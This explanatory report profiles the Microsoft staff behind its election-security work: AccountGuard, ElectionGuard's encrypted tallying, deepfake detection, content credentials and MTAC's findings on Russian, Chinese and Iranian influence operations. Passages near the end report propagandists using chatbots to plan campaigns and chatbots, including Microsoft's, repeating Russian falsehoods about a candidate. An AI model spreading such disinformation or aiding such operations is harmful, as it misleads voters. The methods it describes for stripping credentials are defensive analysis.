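# The leaders of Microsoft's election-integrity work: Tom Burt, Clint Watts, Teresa Hutson and Ginny Badanes

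## The four roles, and how Tom Burt started Microsoft's election work

Microsoft has run a program to protect elections since April 2018. State hackers attack the campaigns, parties and governments that buy its email and office software, and its security staff can see some of those attacks as they happen. Tom Burt, Clint Watts, Teresa Hutson and Ginny Badanes ran the election work or spoke for it in public.

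Burt headed Customer Security and Trust, the division that handled cybersecurity policy and action against state hackers. He started the election program there as the Defending Democracy Program. Watts led the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), whose analysts look for influence operations, which are covert campaigns, usually by a state, to shift opinion or sow distrust in another country. These campaigns need not involve hacking. Hutson led another division, Technology for Fundamental Rights, which housed the election program after it was renamed Democracy Forward. Badanes worked on the program under both names and came to manage it day to day.

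| Person | Titles, with dates | Latest confirmed position |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Burt | Corporate Vice President, Customer Security and Trust (by August 2018) | Same post on October 15, 2024; has since left it |
| Clint Watts | General Manager, Microsoft Threat Analysis Center | Same post on October 23, 2024 |
| Teresa Hutson | Corporate Vice President, Technology for Fundamental Rights (by November 2023); listed under Technology and Corporate Responsibility on posts of April and May 2024 | Corporate Vice President, Technology for Fundamental Rights, on September 25, 2024 |
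| Ginny Badanes | Director of strategic projects, Defending Democracy Program (November 2019); later head of Democracy Forward, the program's new name | General Manager, Tech for Society (undated biography, 2025 or later) |

No dated source gives the day Burt left. His last post in the job, in Microsoft's archive, is from October 15, 2024. His successor is Amy Hogan-Burney, a former FBI and Justice Department lawyer, who signed herself Vice President, Customer Security & Trust in April 2025, in Arsenault and Hogan-Burney's *Why international alignment of cybersecurity regulations needs to be a priority*. A deputy could hold that title. But by November 2025 a podcast host was introducing her as the division's leader, in Afternoon Cyber Tea's *How Microsoft Is Redefining Global Cyber Defense* (2025), and Microsoft lists her as its corporate vice president on a post of May 1, 2026. So Burt had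 gone by November 2025 at the latest, and probably by April. (The same list puts her present title on posts from 2022, when Burt certainly had the job, so the older entries are no help.)

It is less clear whether Watts and Hutson are still at Microsoft. Microsoft's archive lists Watts as head of MTAC two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. The Council of Europe's *Clint Watts*, which describes him as a former Army officer and FBI special agent, is undated. Concordia's *Teresa Hutson* (2024) confirms her post as of September 2024. No later dated source shows whether either of them is still there.

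Badanes's roles are clearer. In *Written Testimony of Ginny Badanes*, Badanes (2019) introduced herself to a House subcommittee as the program's director of strategic projects. Aspen Security Forum's *Ginny Badanes* describes her as general manager of Tech for Society and mentions an honor from 2025, and she was still speaking for Microsoft on elections in September 2026. It is also unclear when Defending Democracy became Democracy Forward, though Burt was still using the old name in September 2020.

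### The program of 2018

Burt was a litigator before he worked on election security. According to his official Microsoft biography, *Tom Burt*, he handled voting rights cases, among others, at a Seattle law firm before he joined the company in 1995, and he ran its litigation group from 1996 to 2007. By August 2018 he headed Customer Security and Trust, as Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, noted in *We are taking new steps against broadening threats to democracy* (2018). He is easy to confuse with another Tom Burt, then chief executive of the voting-machine maker Election Systems & Software, whose *Statement from Tom Burt* (2020) to a House committee is also about election security.

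Tom Burt announced Microsoft's Defending Democracy Program on April 13, 2018. Microsoft's *Announcing the Defending Democracy Program* (2018) lists four aims. The company would protect campaigns from hacking, look for technology to protect voting, work with universities and think tanks against state propaganda, and make online political advertising more transparent, partly by supporting a bill called the Honest Ads Act. When Burt described the program to Congress seventeen months later, in *Written Testimony of Tom Burt* (2019), he listed the first three aims and left out advertising.

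The announcement does not mention AI. The worry in 2018 was a repeat of 2016, when Russian operatives broke into political email accounts and spread propaganda through social media. The program's first services were probably a response to that worry.

### AccountGuard

On August 20, 2018, Burt launched AccountGuard, a free alert service for political organizations. The same day, Microsoft disclosed that it had just stopped a group linked to the Russian government from imitating web domains of the US Senate and two nonprofits.

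Microsoft (2018) opened the service to candidates for federal, state or local office in the United States, party committees, technology vendors that mainly serve campaigns, and some nonprofits. Only organizations that use Office 365 can register. They can then invite staff, volunteers or board members to enroll their personal Outlook.com or Hotmail accounts, with each owner's consent. Analysts at the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center, a team that tracks state hacking groups, look for attacks across both work and personal accounts. When they find one, Microsoft warns the organization and helps it secure its systems.

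Putting the two kinds of account together is useful because an attacker who wants a campaign's secrets may go after a volunteer's private inbox, where the campaign's own technicians cannot see the attack. A pattern across ten such inboxes is also more informative than any one inbox alone. Members also get security training and early access to new protections.

Burt was open about AccountGuard's main limit, that it covers only Microsoft accounts. The best-known hacking victim of 2016, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman John Podesta, had his emails stolen from a Gmail account, which AccountGuard would not have covered.

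Offering the service for free also raised a legal problem, because a company that gives a campaign something of value may be making an illegal contribution. Microsoft asked the Federal Election Commission, which ruled that the company could offer the service to its election-sensitive customers on a nonpartisan basis. According to Burt, other security firms and political bodies then sought similar rulings, so the request may have affected more than Microsoft's own customers.

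Burt told Congress that by September 2019, AccountGuard covered organizations in 26 countries, and Microsoft had sent them 838 notifications of attacks by states. He added that 95% of the attacks had targeted organizations based in the United States, and concluded that American groups should be particularly concerned. He may be right, but the figure is weak support because AccountGuard opened in the United States first and Burt gave no breakdown of members by country, so the 95% could partly reflect who had signed up. We also can't tell from the number of notifications how many attacks succeeded, or how many the warnings stopped.

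AccountGuard has continued since Burt left the job. Microsoft's archive records an expansion to 31 democracies in March 2021. Microsoft expanded the service again in Africa in November 2024, and *What is AccountGuard?* still invites organizations to enroll.

### ElectionGuard, and how to check a secret ballot

Microsoft announced a more ambitious project, ElectionGuard, on May 6, 2019. It is free, open-source software that voting-machine makers could build into their products. The cryptographer Josh Benaloh of Microsoft Research led the underlying research, and the software firm Galois helped write the code.

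The problem it addresses is an old one. A voter would like proof that the count includes her ballot. But if she could show that proof to somebody else, she could also sell her vote, or an employer or relative could force her to reveal it. Microsoft's *Protecting democratic elections through secure, verifiable voting* describes a way to give her the check without the receipt. With the standard cryptographic details filled in, it goes like this:

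1. The voter makes her choices on a screen, or on a paper ballot that a scanner reads.
2. The system encrypts the choices and gives her a tracking code tied to that encrypted ballot.
3. Before casting the ballot, she may test the machine. In the usual form of this test she challenges it to open the encryption it has just made and show that the contents match her choices. An opened ballot does not count, so she then votes afresh. The machine has to commit to an encryption before it learns whether she will challenge it, so it cannot cheat only when nobody is looking.
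4. She casts a ballot that nobody has opened. Any paper version goes into the box as usual.
5. After the polls close, officials combine all the encrypted ballots and decrypt only the total.
6. She enters her code on a public website and confirms that her encrypted ballot is in the record, unaltered. Anyone else can run a program, called a verifier, which checks that every encrypted ballot is properly formed and that the total is correct.

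The fifth step depends on homomorphic encryption, a kind of encryption that allows arithmetic on data while the data stay secret. Write 1 for a vote for a candidate and 0 for no vote. In a typical scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum:

Enc(*a*) × Enc(*b*) = Enc(*a* + *b*)

If three voters' entries for a candidate are 1, 0 and 1, officials multiply the three encrypted entries and decrypt only the product, which gives the total, 2. The encryption also mixes a fresh random number into each entry, so two votes for the same candidate look different and a snoop cannot match them up. Without the check that ballots are "properly formed," a rigged machine could encrypt a 50 where only a 0 or a 1 belongs.

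The tracking code leads only to a scrambled ballot, so the voter can't use it to show a vote buyer how she voted. She still has reason to trust what the ballot contains, because she or other voters tested the machine in step 3.

Not everybody has to check. Microsoft's *What is ElectionGuard?* (2020) claims that if 1% of voters checked, it would be almost impossible to tamper with more than 100 votes out of 100 million undetected. This is somewhat overstated. If each altered vote has a 1% chance of belonging to someone who checks, the chance that nobody notices *k* altered votes is 0.99 to the power *k*. That is about 37% for 100 votes, about 5% for 300 and below 1% for 500. The broader point still holds, since a few hundred votes in 100 million would rarely matter, but it assumes that the checkers are a random sample and that officials act on their complaints.

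The method makes cheating by the voting system detectable. Galois' *Protecting Election Integrity with ElectionGuard* (2019) limits this guarantee to *properly implemented* systems. Officials who discover fraud still need a way to recover the right result, which is one reason to keep paper records. The method also doesn't protect voter registration databases, which Burt described to Congress as vulnerable because they are regularly online.

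Burt told Congress that the software would enable "the most secure and trustworthy elections in the history of the United States". Microsoft had released the code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, only that week. The Fulcrum's *Software to give voters some security piece of mind* reported that the software would probably not be ready for the 2020 election, and it wasn't. Microsoft ran a successful first pilot in Fulton, Wisconsin, but conceded in March 2020 that wide deployment was some time off.

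Microsoft originally planned to pilot ElectionGuard in 2020, with "significant deployments" in later elections, and suppliers of more than half of American voting machines were exploring the software. One of those suppliers, Hart InterCivic, entered a formal partnership with Microsoft in June 2021. That is the last ElectionGuard announcement in Microsoft's archive of posts on the program, and the archive has no dated source showing how widely election offices have used the software since. The cryptography was mature, with more than thirty years of research behind it. Getting it into certified machines was harder, and Burt spent a good deal of his appearance before Congress explaining why.

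### What Burt told Congress in 2019

Burt appeared before the House Judiciary Committee on September 27, 2019. His written statement is mostly about hacking. Microsoft had notified nearly 10,000 customers in the previous year that state hackers had targeted or compromised them. Most of the activity came from Iran, North Korea and Russia, and Burt acknowledged that many of the attacks had nothing to do with elections. He warned more specifically about a pattern he said Microsoft had seen before the 2016 American election and the 2017 French presidential election, in which hackers first targeted think tanks and nonprofits close to the candidates, then campaigns and election systems. He said he was seeing the first stage again and expected the second in 2020.

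He also endorsed a warning from Chris Krebs, then head of the federal cybersecurity agency, that criminals could lock up voter registration systems with ransomware near election day. According to Microsoft's archive, on October 20, 2020, two weeks before the vote, Burt reported on the company's action against Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread ransomware.

Several certified voting systems still ran Windows 7, which dated from 2009 and which Microsoft was about to stop supporting. The company had just offered free security updates for them through the end of 2020. But federal certification applied to the exact software that a laboratory had tested, so even a minor patch meant going through certification again. Election officials who fixed a known security hole would therefore lose their certificate. Of 57 certified systems, 52 met a standard from 2005 and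 the other five met one from 2002 that had no security requirements.

Burt therefore asked Congress for steady federal funding for state and local election offices, which had been receiving money in bursts. He also asked it to press the Election Assistance Commission, the federal body that certifies voting machines, for new standards that would let officials install patches quickly, and to support international cooperation against foreign interference in elections. The argument for faster patching holds up, although Microsoft had an interest in the new standards because slow certification also kept ElectionGuard out of the market, as Burt himself said.

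Burt gave disinformation much less space. He argued that Russia had probably achieved its main goal in 2016, to undermine Americans' trust in their elections, even though Senate investigators had found no evidence of altered votes. He offered no measure of that loss of trust. Near the end, under emerging threats, he discussed deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. He said they could ruin reputations, fabricate evidence and weaken trust in democratic institutions. He proposed to address them through Microsoft's own AI principles and joint work with universities and other companies on technical fixes, and did not ask Congress for anything on the subject.

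### The deepfake detector of 2020

On September 1, 2020, Burt and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, announced two technical tools in *New steps to combat disinformation*. It opened with research by Jacob Shapiro of Princeton, who had counted 96 foreign influence campaigns on social media against 30 countries between 2013 and 2019. About a quarter of the campaigns targeted the United States. The figures show that influence campaigns were common, but they are little evidence about deepfakes, since a campaign can distort facts with ordinary text and pictures.

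The first tool, Video Authenticator, took a photo or video and returned a percentage chance that someone had manipulated it with AI. For video, it updated the percentage frame by frame during playback. It looked for the blending boundary, roughly the seam where software has joined a new face to the original picture, and for slight fading or grey tones that a person might miss. Microsoft built it with FaceForensics++, a public collection of manipulated faces, and tested it on another from the DeepFake Detection Challenge. Burt and Horvitz published no error rate in the post.

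They presented the tool as a short-term help for the election two months away. They warned that every detector misses some fakes, and they thought it "inevitable" that deepfakes would "beat conventional detection technology" because the AI behind them keeps learning. The tool's reliance on seams also suggests that it would become less useful over time, since a video that AI generates from scratch has no original picture underneath and so need not have a seam. Microsoft did not release the tool to the public. Newsrooms and campaigns could get it only through Reality Defender 2020, an initiative of the San Francisco-based AI Foundation, which was to explain the tool's limits to them.

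The second tool instead helped honest publishers prove their material's provenance, meaning where it came from. A publisher's software computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and attaches it to the file along with a certificate that identifies the publisher. A reader program, for instance in the viewer's browser, then computes the hash again and compares the two. If they match and the certificate is valid, the viewer knows who issued the file and that nobody has changed it since. Signed data of this kind later became commonly known as content credentials, which record who made a file, when and with what tools.

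Burt and Horvitz expected provenance to matter more in the longer term, and their reasoning seems sound. A detector has to keep up with each new generation of fakes, while a signature check works the same way however good the fakes become. But a valid signature shows only where a video came from and that it is intact, not whether it is truthful. Viewers can also learn almost nothing from a missing signature until most honest publishers sign their work, which is why Burt and Horvitz stressed wide adoption.

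No dated source records what became of Video Authenticator after the 2020 campaign, but the provenance work is better documented. In Microsoft's *What can we do?* (2021), Horvitz reported that Project Origin, a partnership with the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and *The New York Times*, had a working proof of concept for signed news video. He later described a prototype to CBS News, in *Creating a "lie detector" for deepfakes*, that would show viewers a gold symbol and the words "Content Credentials incomplete" when someone had tampered with a video. The reporter thought the credentials would not be enough on their own, and that laws and public education would also be needed.

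## Clint Watts on foreign influence and AI fakes

In 2019 Tom Burt listed deepfakes among emerging threats. By 2023 almost anyone could make one, and Clint Watts's job was to determine whether Russia, Iran and China were using them to fool voters. He said publicly in 2023 and 2024 that all three were trying, but that it mostly wasn't working.

Watts came to the subject from counterterrorism. After the Army and the FBI, he was executive officer of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. In GZERO Media's *Foreign Influence, Cyberspace, and Geopolitics* (2023), a podcast that Microsoft co-produced, he said his team first saw Russian accounts posing as Americans in January 2014. In March 2017 he testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on Russian influence campaigns. He founded Miburo, a small firm that tracked such campaigns. Microsoft bought it in July 2022, according to a Milken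 Institute biography, and the group became MTAC.

### How MTAC traces a campaign and judges its impact

In November 2023, MTAC had 28 staff who between them spoke 13 languages. Watts compared the team to a newspaper. An analyst covers a beat, such as Russian operations in Africa, reads the conversations there and notices when something looks suspicious. Colleagues with technical skills then look for evidence of who is behind it.

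Some of that evidence is about timing. The early Russian accounts claimed to be American but worked in shifts on Moscow time, so they were posting about Syria at two in the morning U.S. time. Groups of accounts may also switch topics together, from Venezuela one day to Cuba the next. Shared equipment is stronger evidence. In one investigation, MTAC found more than 30 websites that looked local to their readers but ran from the same three internet addresses and carried content pushed from Beijing. MTAC can also match leaks to hacks. Microsoft's analysts who track hacking see a break-in at an official's account, MTAC sees the stolen documents surface, and the first account to post them usually has ties to the hacker.

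MTAC uses the term "actor" for a set of techniques and infrastructure used repeatedly to send a consistent message to a particular audience, and it gives each actor a name. Most campaigns come from actors it already knows. According to Microsoft's *5 things you need to know about tracking today's nation-state threats* (2025), analysts could often be quite sure within minutes who had made a piece of content during the 2024 US election.

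Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. Thirty websites rarely end up on three addresses by chance, and Microsoft can see technical data that outside researchers can't. A familiar style is weaker evidence, because others can copy it and an analyst who expects a certain group may be too ready to find it. Microsoft gives no error rate for these quick attributions. Still, its attributions to the best-known Russian actors have held up fairly well, since the US Justice Department and several independent research groups have named the same actors.

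MTAC judges whether a campaign matters by how many people it reaches, whether it touches a sensitive subject at a sensitive moment, and how long it lasts as it moves between platforms. Microsoft estimates that, by that standard, about 5% of actors cause 95% of the impact. The estimate depends on MTAC's definition of impact, which does not include changes in what people believe.

MTAC added a checklist for AI content in April 2024, in Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024). Its analysts worry more about a fake if it mixes a little AI with real material, uses audio, reaches people in private, arrives during a crisis, or imitates somebody the audience doesn't know well. The analysts generalized from cases to make the checklist, and most of Watts's public comments about AI that year were versions of it.

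### What MTAC found in 2023 and 2024

Russia began its 2024 campaign more slowly than in 2016 or 2020. But by April, MTAC was tracking at least 70 Russia-affiliated sets of activity that pushed messages about Ukraine, mainly to weaken American support for it. The most prolific groups had ties to Russia's Presidential Administration, whereas the intelligence services and a troll farm had led the 2016 campaign.

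One of the groups was Storm-1516, MTAC's label for a Russia-linked operation that became known for staged videos accusing politicians of misconduct. Typically, a supposed whistleblower made a false claim on a video channel created for the purpose. Websites that seemed unconnected, with names like DC Weekly, then covered the claim as news. Days or weeks later, Americans were repeating it, probably without knowing where it came from.

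China relied on AI more than Russia did. A network called Storm-1376, or Spamouflage, used AI-generated content on many themes, and accounts linked to the Communist Party posted AI images during the 2023 wildfires on Maui. Chinese accounts also posed as American voters, but had little success at first. Two posts MTAC reproduced had about 3,000 views each.

Iran was quiet in April. MTAC expected it to start late and to combine hacking with propaganda, as it had in 2020, and this prediction was roughly right. In June an Iranian group broke into a political operative's personal account and used it to send a phishing email to a presidential campaign. Microsoft's software blocked the email.

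In early September 2024, Watts told the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington that in 14 months his team had logged hundreds of cases of states using AI "in some form".

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, presented MTAC's findings to the Senate Intelligence Committee on September 18, 48 days before the election. In *Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries*, Smith (2024) told the senators that Iranian operations leaned against Donald Trump and Russian ones against Kamala Harris, while China showed no clear preference. The largest audience figures he cited were for Storm-1516. Its video of supposed Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump drew several million impressions. Another, in which supposed Harris supporters assaulted a Trump supporter, drew at least five million, and a false story that Harris had been in a hit-and-run reportedly drew over two million views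 in a week.

Smith described all three videos as staged and did not attribute any of them to AI. He said that AI had so far been "less impactful than many had feared" and that Microsoft had seen no impactful use of it in the US election, though he would not promise the same for the remaining weeks. He also said Microsoft did not know whether an Iranian group's break-in at a county government in a swing state had anything to do with the election.

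### Simple fakes travel furthest

Watts made this claim at an event of the Aspen Institute and Columbia University, which The Register covered on April 2, 2024. He predicted that most of the year's fakes would be shallow and that "the simplest manipulations will travel the furthest on the internet." As an example, he said Russian actors had been posting a picture with a real news organization's logo on it, and this got millions of shares.

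Watts thought the best fakes put a small lie between two pieces of real material, which leaves fact-checkers little to disprove. Such fakes are also cheap to make. Two weeks later MTAC reported that fake news stories with copied logos got several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video it had assessed. It did not publish the figures for this comparison.

Breaking Defense's *Deepfakes deepfail* reported that Watts told the Billington summit in September that all the Russian actors MTAC watched had tried deepfakes and then gone back to small video edits. He said this was partly because AI video was "mostly not quite there", even with new tools such as OpenAI's Sora. That reason would hold only while the tools stayed poor. MTAC had warned in April that if a sophisticated deepfake appeared in November, the tool behind it was probably not yet on the market.

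### Audio deceives more easily than video

In November 2023, Watts told GZERO Media that robocalls worried him more than deepfake videos as an AI threat to elections. Two months later, a robocall with a cloned voice of President Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary.

His reasons, given at the Aspen event, were that a voice can be cloned from less data than a face and that a listener has no gestures or background to check. He cited the Biden robocalls and a recording from Slovakia in which the politician Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to be talking. (MTAC's April report places this in Slovakia's presidential election, but the recording circulated just before the parliamentary election of September 2023.) In September 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024), he added that audio works best in a crisis, when people fall for things they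 would normally doubt.

The reasoning is plausible, but two cases are not much evidence. An American political consultant was behind the robocalls, so they are evidence about the medium but not about foreign states. Šimečka's party lost, but the recording may not have been the reason. In a counterexample from Taiwan, Chinese propagandists faked audio of a politician endorsing a rival candidate, but people quickly recognized it as a fake, and it was taken down.

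### Crowds spot fakes of famous people

Watts said in the 2023 podcast that there had been very sophisticated fakes of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin since the invasion of Ukraine, "and they haven't worked." He explained that somebody in a large audience remembers the original footage, or knows that the man was elsewhere that day, and says so. He repeated the point in April 2024, and by September he was calling audiences "remarkably brilliant" at detecting deepfakes in crowds and saying that people who were alone tended to get duped.

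The mechanism makes sense for presidents, but it protects local election workers much less because few voters have ever seen them. MTAC identified that risk in its April report.

This is also hard to verify, because MTAC can log a fake that a crowd exposes but may never log one that convinces everybody. So its collection probably makes crowds look better at spotting fakes than they are, though no one knows by how much.

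### AI gives propagandists more output, not better output

Watts's main message at the Billington summit was that with AI "you can make more of everything", but that doesn't make it good. He had never seen an AI come up with the kind of brilliant narrative that sticks. He said the Russians had returned to methods they had refined over decades. The Chinese used more AI but had fewer people who had lived abroad, and they kept getting the cultural context wrong. The AI news anchors that delivered Chinese messages before Taiwan's election looked uncanny. Watts thought the most overlooked use of language models was producing more text in foreign languages.

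This is slightly inconsistent with what he had said ten months earlier, in November 2023. He thought then that it was too early to judge, but he expected AI to help propagandists mostly by showing them what an audience cares about and which messenger and timing would suit it. If AI can do that, it improves propaganda as well as producing more of it.

### How much of this MTAC could measure

The claims do not distinguish between how often fakes appear, how many people see them, and whether they change votes. MTAC was in a reasonable position to study the fakes' frequency and a weaker one to study their reach, but it had no way to measure their effect on votes.

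Microsoft identified more than 200 cases of adversaries using AI to create fake content in July 2025, more than double the figure for July 2024, according to Klepper (2025) of the Associated Press. Some of the growth may come from Microsoft looking harder. The count also probably misses a lot of AI-written text, the use Watts considered most valuable, because such text is harder to recognize than a cloned news anchor.

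To measure reach, MTAC depended largely on the view and share counts displayed by social media platforms, most of which Microsoft does not run. One user can also account for several impressions, so impression counts can exceed the number of people reached.

Worse, view counts can be fake. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) describes a Bloomberg investigation of Russian posts on X before the 2026 midterms. Some of these posts gained up to 200,000 views in their first hour and then stopped gaining views, with almost no likes or reposts. No source shows whether Russian operators were already using bots to inflate view counts in 2024. If they were, some of the millions of views Smith cited came from bots, and fake logos may have seemed to spread furthest partly because the operators used their bots on those posts. MTAC's interest in how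 long content lasts offers some protection, because a post that only bots have viewed is unlikely to spread to other platforms.

MTAC's method can't show whether fakes affected voting. That would require comparing voters who saw a fake with similar voters who didn't. When Smith said that AI had been less impactful than feared, his evidence covered reach and visible deception. That evidence is useful because a video nobody watches can't persuade anyone directly, but it would not reveal a modest effect on turnout in one close race.

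Researchers also disagree about what to look for. Darren Linvill of Clemson University said in NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) that he doubts these campaigns change people's minds and thinks they reinforce existing beliefs. Lisa Kaplan, who founded the threat-intelligence company Alethea, thinks the final posts before an election are meant to affect turnout by making people angry or afraid.

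### MTAC's publications since October 2024

The latest post on a July 2026 copy of Watts's author page on Microsoft's policy blog was from October 23, 2024. In March 2026, the list of reports on the team's own page still began with the one from just before the 2024 election.

MTAC has published since, but inside other Microsoft documents. The account of its method came out in August 2025. That October, Microsoft (2025) gave a page of its yearly *Digital Defense Report* to MTAC's findings on AI, which were less reassuring than Watts had been. MTAC now saw "AI-first actors", groups that prefer AI to older methods. They try to flood the public with synthetic media, even if none of it is very good, until audiences stop caring and detection systems can't keep up. Microsoft also said that AI was making operations more effective, citing average impact scores, which don't measure persuasion.

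The next edition, from Microsoft (2026), covers July 2025 to June 2026 and has a chapter on nation-state threats but none devoted to influence operations. When Russian videos about the midterms spread on X in October 2026, the researchers who traced them for NPR and Meduza came from Clemson, Alethea and the analysis firm Graphika.

### How states used AI in 2026

The Russian fakes of 2026 partly support Watts's claims. One bot network put deepfakes of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher under the logos of real news outlets, the same trick he had described in 2024. The lack of likes and reposts fits his view that people recognize fakes of famous people, but it could also mean that hardly any real people saw them.

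Linvill told NPR that Storm-1516 films real actors and uses AI to give them other people's faces. This is the mix of real and fake that Watts considered most effective, but it is also a deepfake, so the Russians' retreat from deepfakes did not last. One such video, aimed at the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico, had about 857,000 views within a day, by Alethea's count. The best-known American cases of 2026 are also videos. They don't refute Watts's claim about audio, but they make his relative lack of concern about video look dated.

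His claim about quality has held up least well, because much of the new activity happens before voters see anything. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported that foreign operators had used ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns. Anthropic found Russian and Iranian users building networks of fake profiles and news sites. OpenAI described a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank in Latin America and hire staff who didn't know whom they were working for. Iranian operators used AI to polish articles and pitches to editors, and about a dozen online outlets accepted and published the results, which is a tougher test of quality than view counts.

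Propagandists have also started to target chatbots. CASM Technology, a research laboratory, gave chatbots 3,000 queries and found that they cited falsehoods from a Russian propaganda group as legitimate in nearly 500 cases. Watts said people get duped when they are alone, as they are when they ask a chatbot about a candidate.

In mid-October it wasn't clear that foreign states were using AI planning against the midterms, and Drozdiak's sources thought any effect would be difficult to determine. Still, such planning exposes a gap in MTAC's approach. An analyst who collects fakes from social media can see what a campaign published, but only the company that runs the chatbot can see that an operator asked it whom to target. In November 2023 Watts guessed that AI would mainly help propagandists understand their audiences, which was closer to this use of AI than anything he said at the Billington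 summit.

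## Teresa Hutson and Microsoft's promises on election deepfakes

Teresa Hutson announced much of what Microsoft promised to do about fakes, while Clint Watts reported on them. Elections were only part of her job. Her posts in Microsoft's archive, from December 2022 to October 2024, also cover internet access, job skills in Africa and support for newsrooms.

No source describes Hutson's formal authority over the election work, but her role was probably more to answer for Microsoft's promises than to control how they were carried out. Her division included Democracy Forward, but many of the promises depended on other parts of the company. Engineers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, built the tool for signing videos, and the advisers for campaigns were part of Microsoft Philanthropies. When a senator asked whether Microsoft was keeping its promises, Hutson signed the reply.

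### The five promises of November 2023

In *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections* (November 7, 2023), Smith and Hutson made five promises for the 2024 elections.

One promise was a service that would let campaigns attach content credentials to their images and videos. Microsoft delivered it roughly on schedule. US campaigns already had access by April 2024, when Hutson published Microsoft's *Expanding our Content Integrity tools to support global elections* and opened the tools to EU parties and news organizations worldwide. The tools were a private web application for signing files, a phone app made with Truepic that signs photos, video and audio during recording, and a public website where anyone could check a file. The preview was free through 2024. Hutson conceded that credentials were "not a panacea" for deepfakes. She did not say how many campaigns had signed anything.

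Microsoft also promised a Campaign Success Team to advise campaigns on AI, foreign influence and security. It was working by April, when Hutson told parties to contact it for access to the signing tools. Its staff and others later briefed parties on several continents, and Ginny Badanes helped lead that work.

Smith and Hutson promised election authorities an Election Communications Hub, which would give them direct access to Microsoft's security and support teams in the days and weeks before a vote. Hutson later confirmed that the hubs existed but didn't name an authority that had used one. Election offices have good reasons to keep security problems quiet, so the omission isn't very suspicious.

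The promise to support new laws was the easiest to keep, and Smith and Hutson acted on it in the announcement itself by endorsing the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bill from two Democratic and two Republican senators. The bill would ban the use of AI to make materially deceptive content about federal candidates for political ads, with exceptions for parody, satire and newsrooms. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive law by March 2026, judging by a letter from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, published by his office in *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). As Smith and Hutson described it, the ban would apply to people who make deceptive ads, so it would do little to deter an operator in Moscow and would require little of companies that sell AI tools.

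Finally, Microsoft promised that Bing would direct voters to reliable election information. The National Association of State Election Directors gave Microsoft the official website for every US state and territory, and for the European election Bing linked to European Parliament sources in 24 languages. This promise covered search, but voters have since begun to ask chatbots instead. In October 2026 Microsoft's AI tool repeated false claims from the Russia-linked video about James Talarico, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

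Microsoft did most of what it had promised for 2024, though almost all the evidence for this comes from Microsoft. That evidence shows that the services existed, but doesn't show that many people used them.

### What a signed video proves

If a Senate candidate records a video promising to oppose a new dam, a staffer can upload it to the signing application, which attaches the credentials in a signed bundle called a manifest. A voter can then upload the file to the public checking site and see that the campaign issued the video.

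An opponent might want the candidate to seem to support the dam. If he changes her words in the signed file, the check fails. He can avoid this by removing the manifest, which is relatively easy, as The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out when Hutson expanded the tools. He can also make a fake from scratch without signing it.

| What the voter has | What the check finds | What she can conclude |
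|---|---|---|
| The campaign's signed video | Valid credentials | The campaign issued it, though the candidate may be lying |
| The signed video, altered later | A broken signature | Somebody changed it after signing |
| The real video with its credentials stripped | Nothing | Very little |
| A fake that nobody signed | Nothing | Very little |
| A real clip that a spectator filmed at a rally | Nothing | Very little |

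She could learn more from a missing credential if signing were common. Suppose a share *s* of genuine videos still carry their credentials when voters see them, and fakes never do. Then finding no credentials multiplies the odds that a video is fake by 1/(1 − *s*). The odds rise by about a twentieth if *s* is 5%, and tenfold if it is 90%.

Microsoft's public statements made the system sound stronger than this. Matt Masterson, who directed information integrity for Democracy Forward, told the Senate in *Protecting Elections and Safeguarding Democracy in the Age of AI* (2023) that campaigns could claim what is authentic, "thereby enabling consumers to reject that which is not." That works only if nearly every honest publisher signs its content. Most real footage is unsigned, so a voter who followed his advice would reject it. Smith and Hutson also wrote that credentials travel with a file and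 create "a permanent record", which is wrong if anyone can strip them.

Smith, Hutson and Masterson had all described credentials as a kind of watermark. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), by Microsoft's own researchers, distinguishes credentials, which are attached data, from invisible watermarks, which are slight changes to the picture or sound itself. The difference matters because a watermark can survive when the attached data do not.

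The researchers recommend using both. The watermark holds an identifying number, so if somebody strips the manifest, a checker can read the number from the picture and fetch the manifest from a database. This would restore the manifest for the candidate's stripped video, but it would not expose a fake made with a tool that adds neither credentials nor a watermark. Making watermark detectors public is also risky, since an attacker could keep altering a file and testing it until the watermark disappeared.

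Young and colleagues also warn about "reversal" attacks, which make real material look synthetic or synthetic material look real. For example, somebody could use an AI editor to change a patch of sky in a real, embarrassing photo of a politician. The editor would correctly label the result as AI-modified, and viewers would dismiss the whole photo. The researchers propose, among other remedies, showing which part of the picture changed. According to The Decoder, it was unclear whether Microsoft would follow its own recommendations.

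### The Munich accord and the $2 million fund

Microsoft's promises of November 2023 bound only Microsoft. On February 16, 2024, Brad Smith announced a voluntary industry agreement, the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, which companies signed at the Munich Security Conference. It covered audio, video and images that falsify what candidates or election officials look like, say or do. In an April post, Hutson counted 20 companies besides Microsoft. By May, the list from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2024) had 26 signatories, two of which, GitHub and LinkedIn, belong to Microsoft.

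The signatories also undertook to support public awareness, and this led to Hutson's next announcement. On May 7, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Societal Resilience Fund, worth $2 million, to teach voters and vulnerable communities about AI. Microsoft (2024) named four recipients:

- Older Adults Technology Services, part of the American retirement organization AARP, would train Americans over 50 in the basics of AI. OATS, as it is known, received $450,000.
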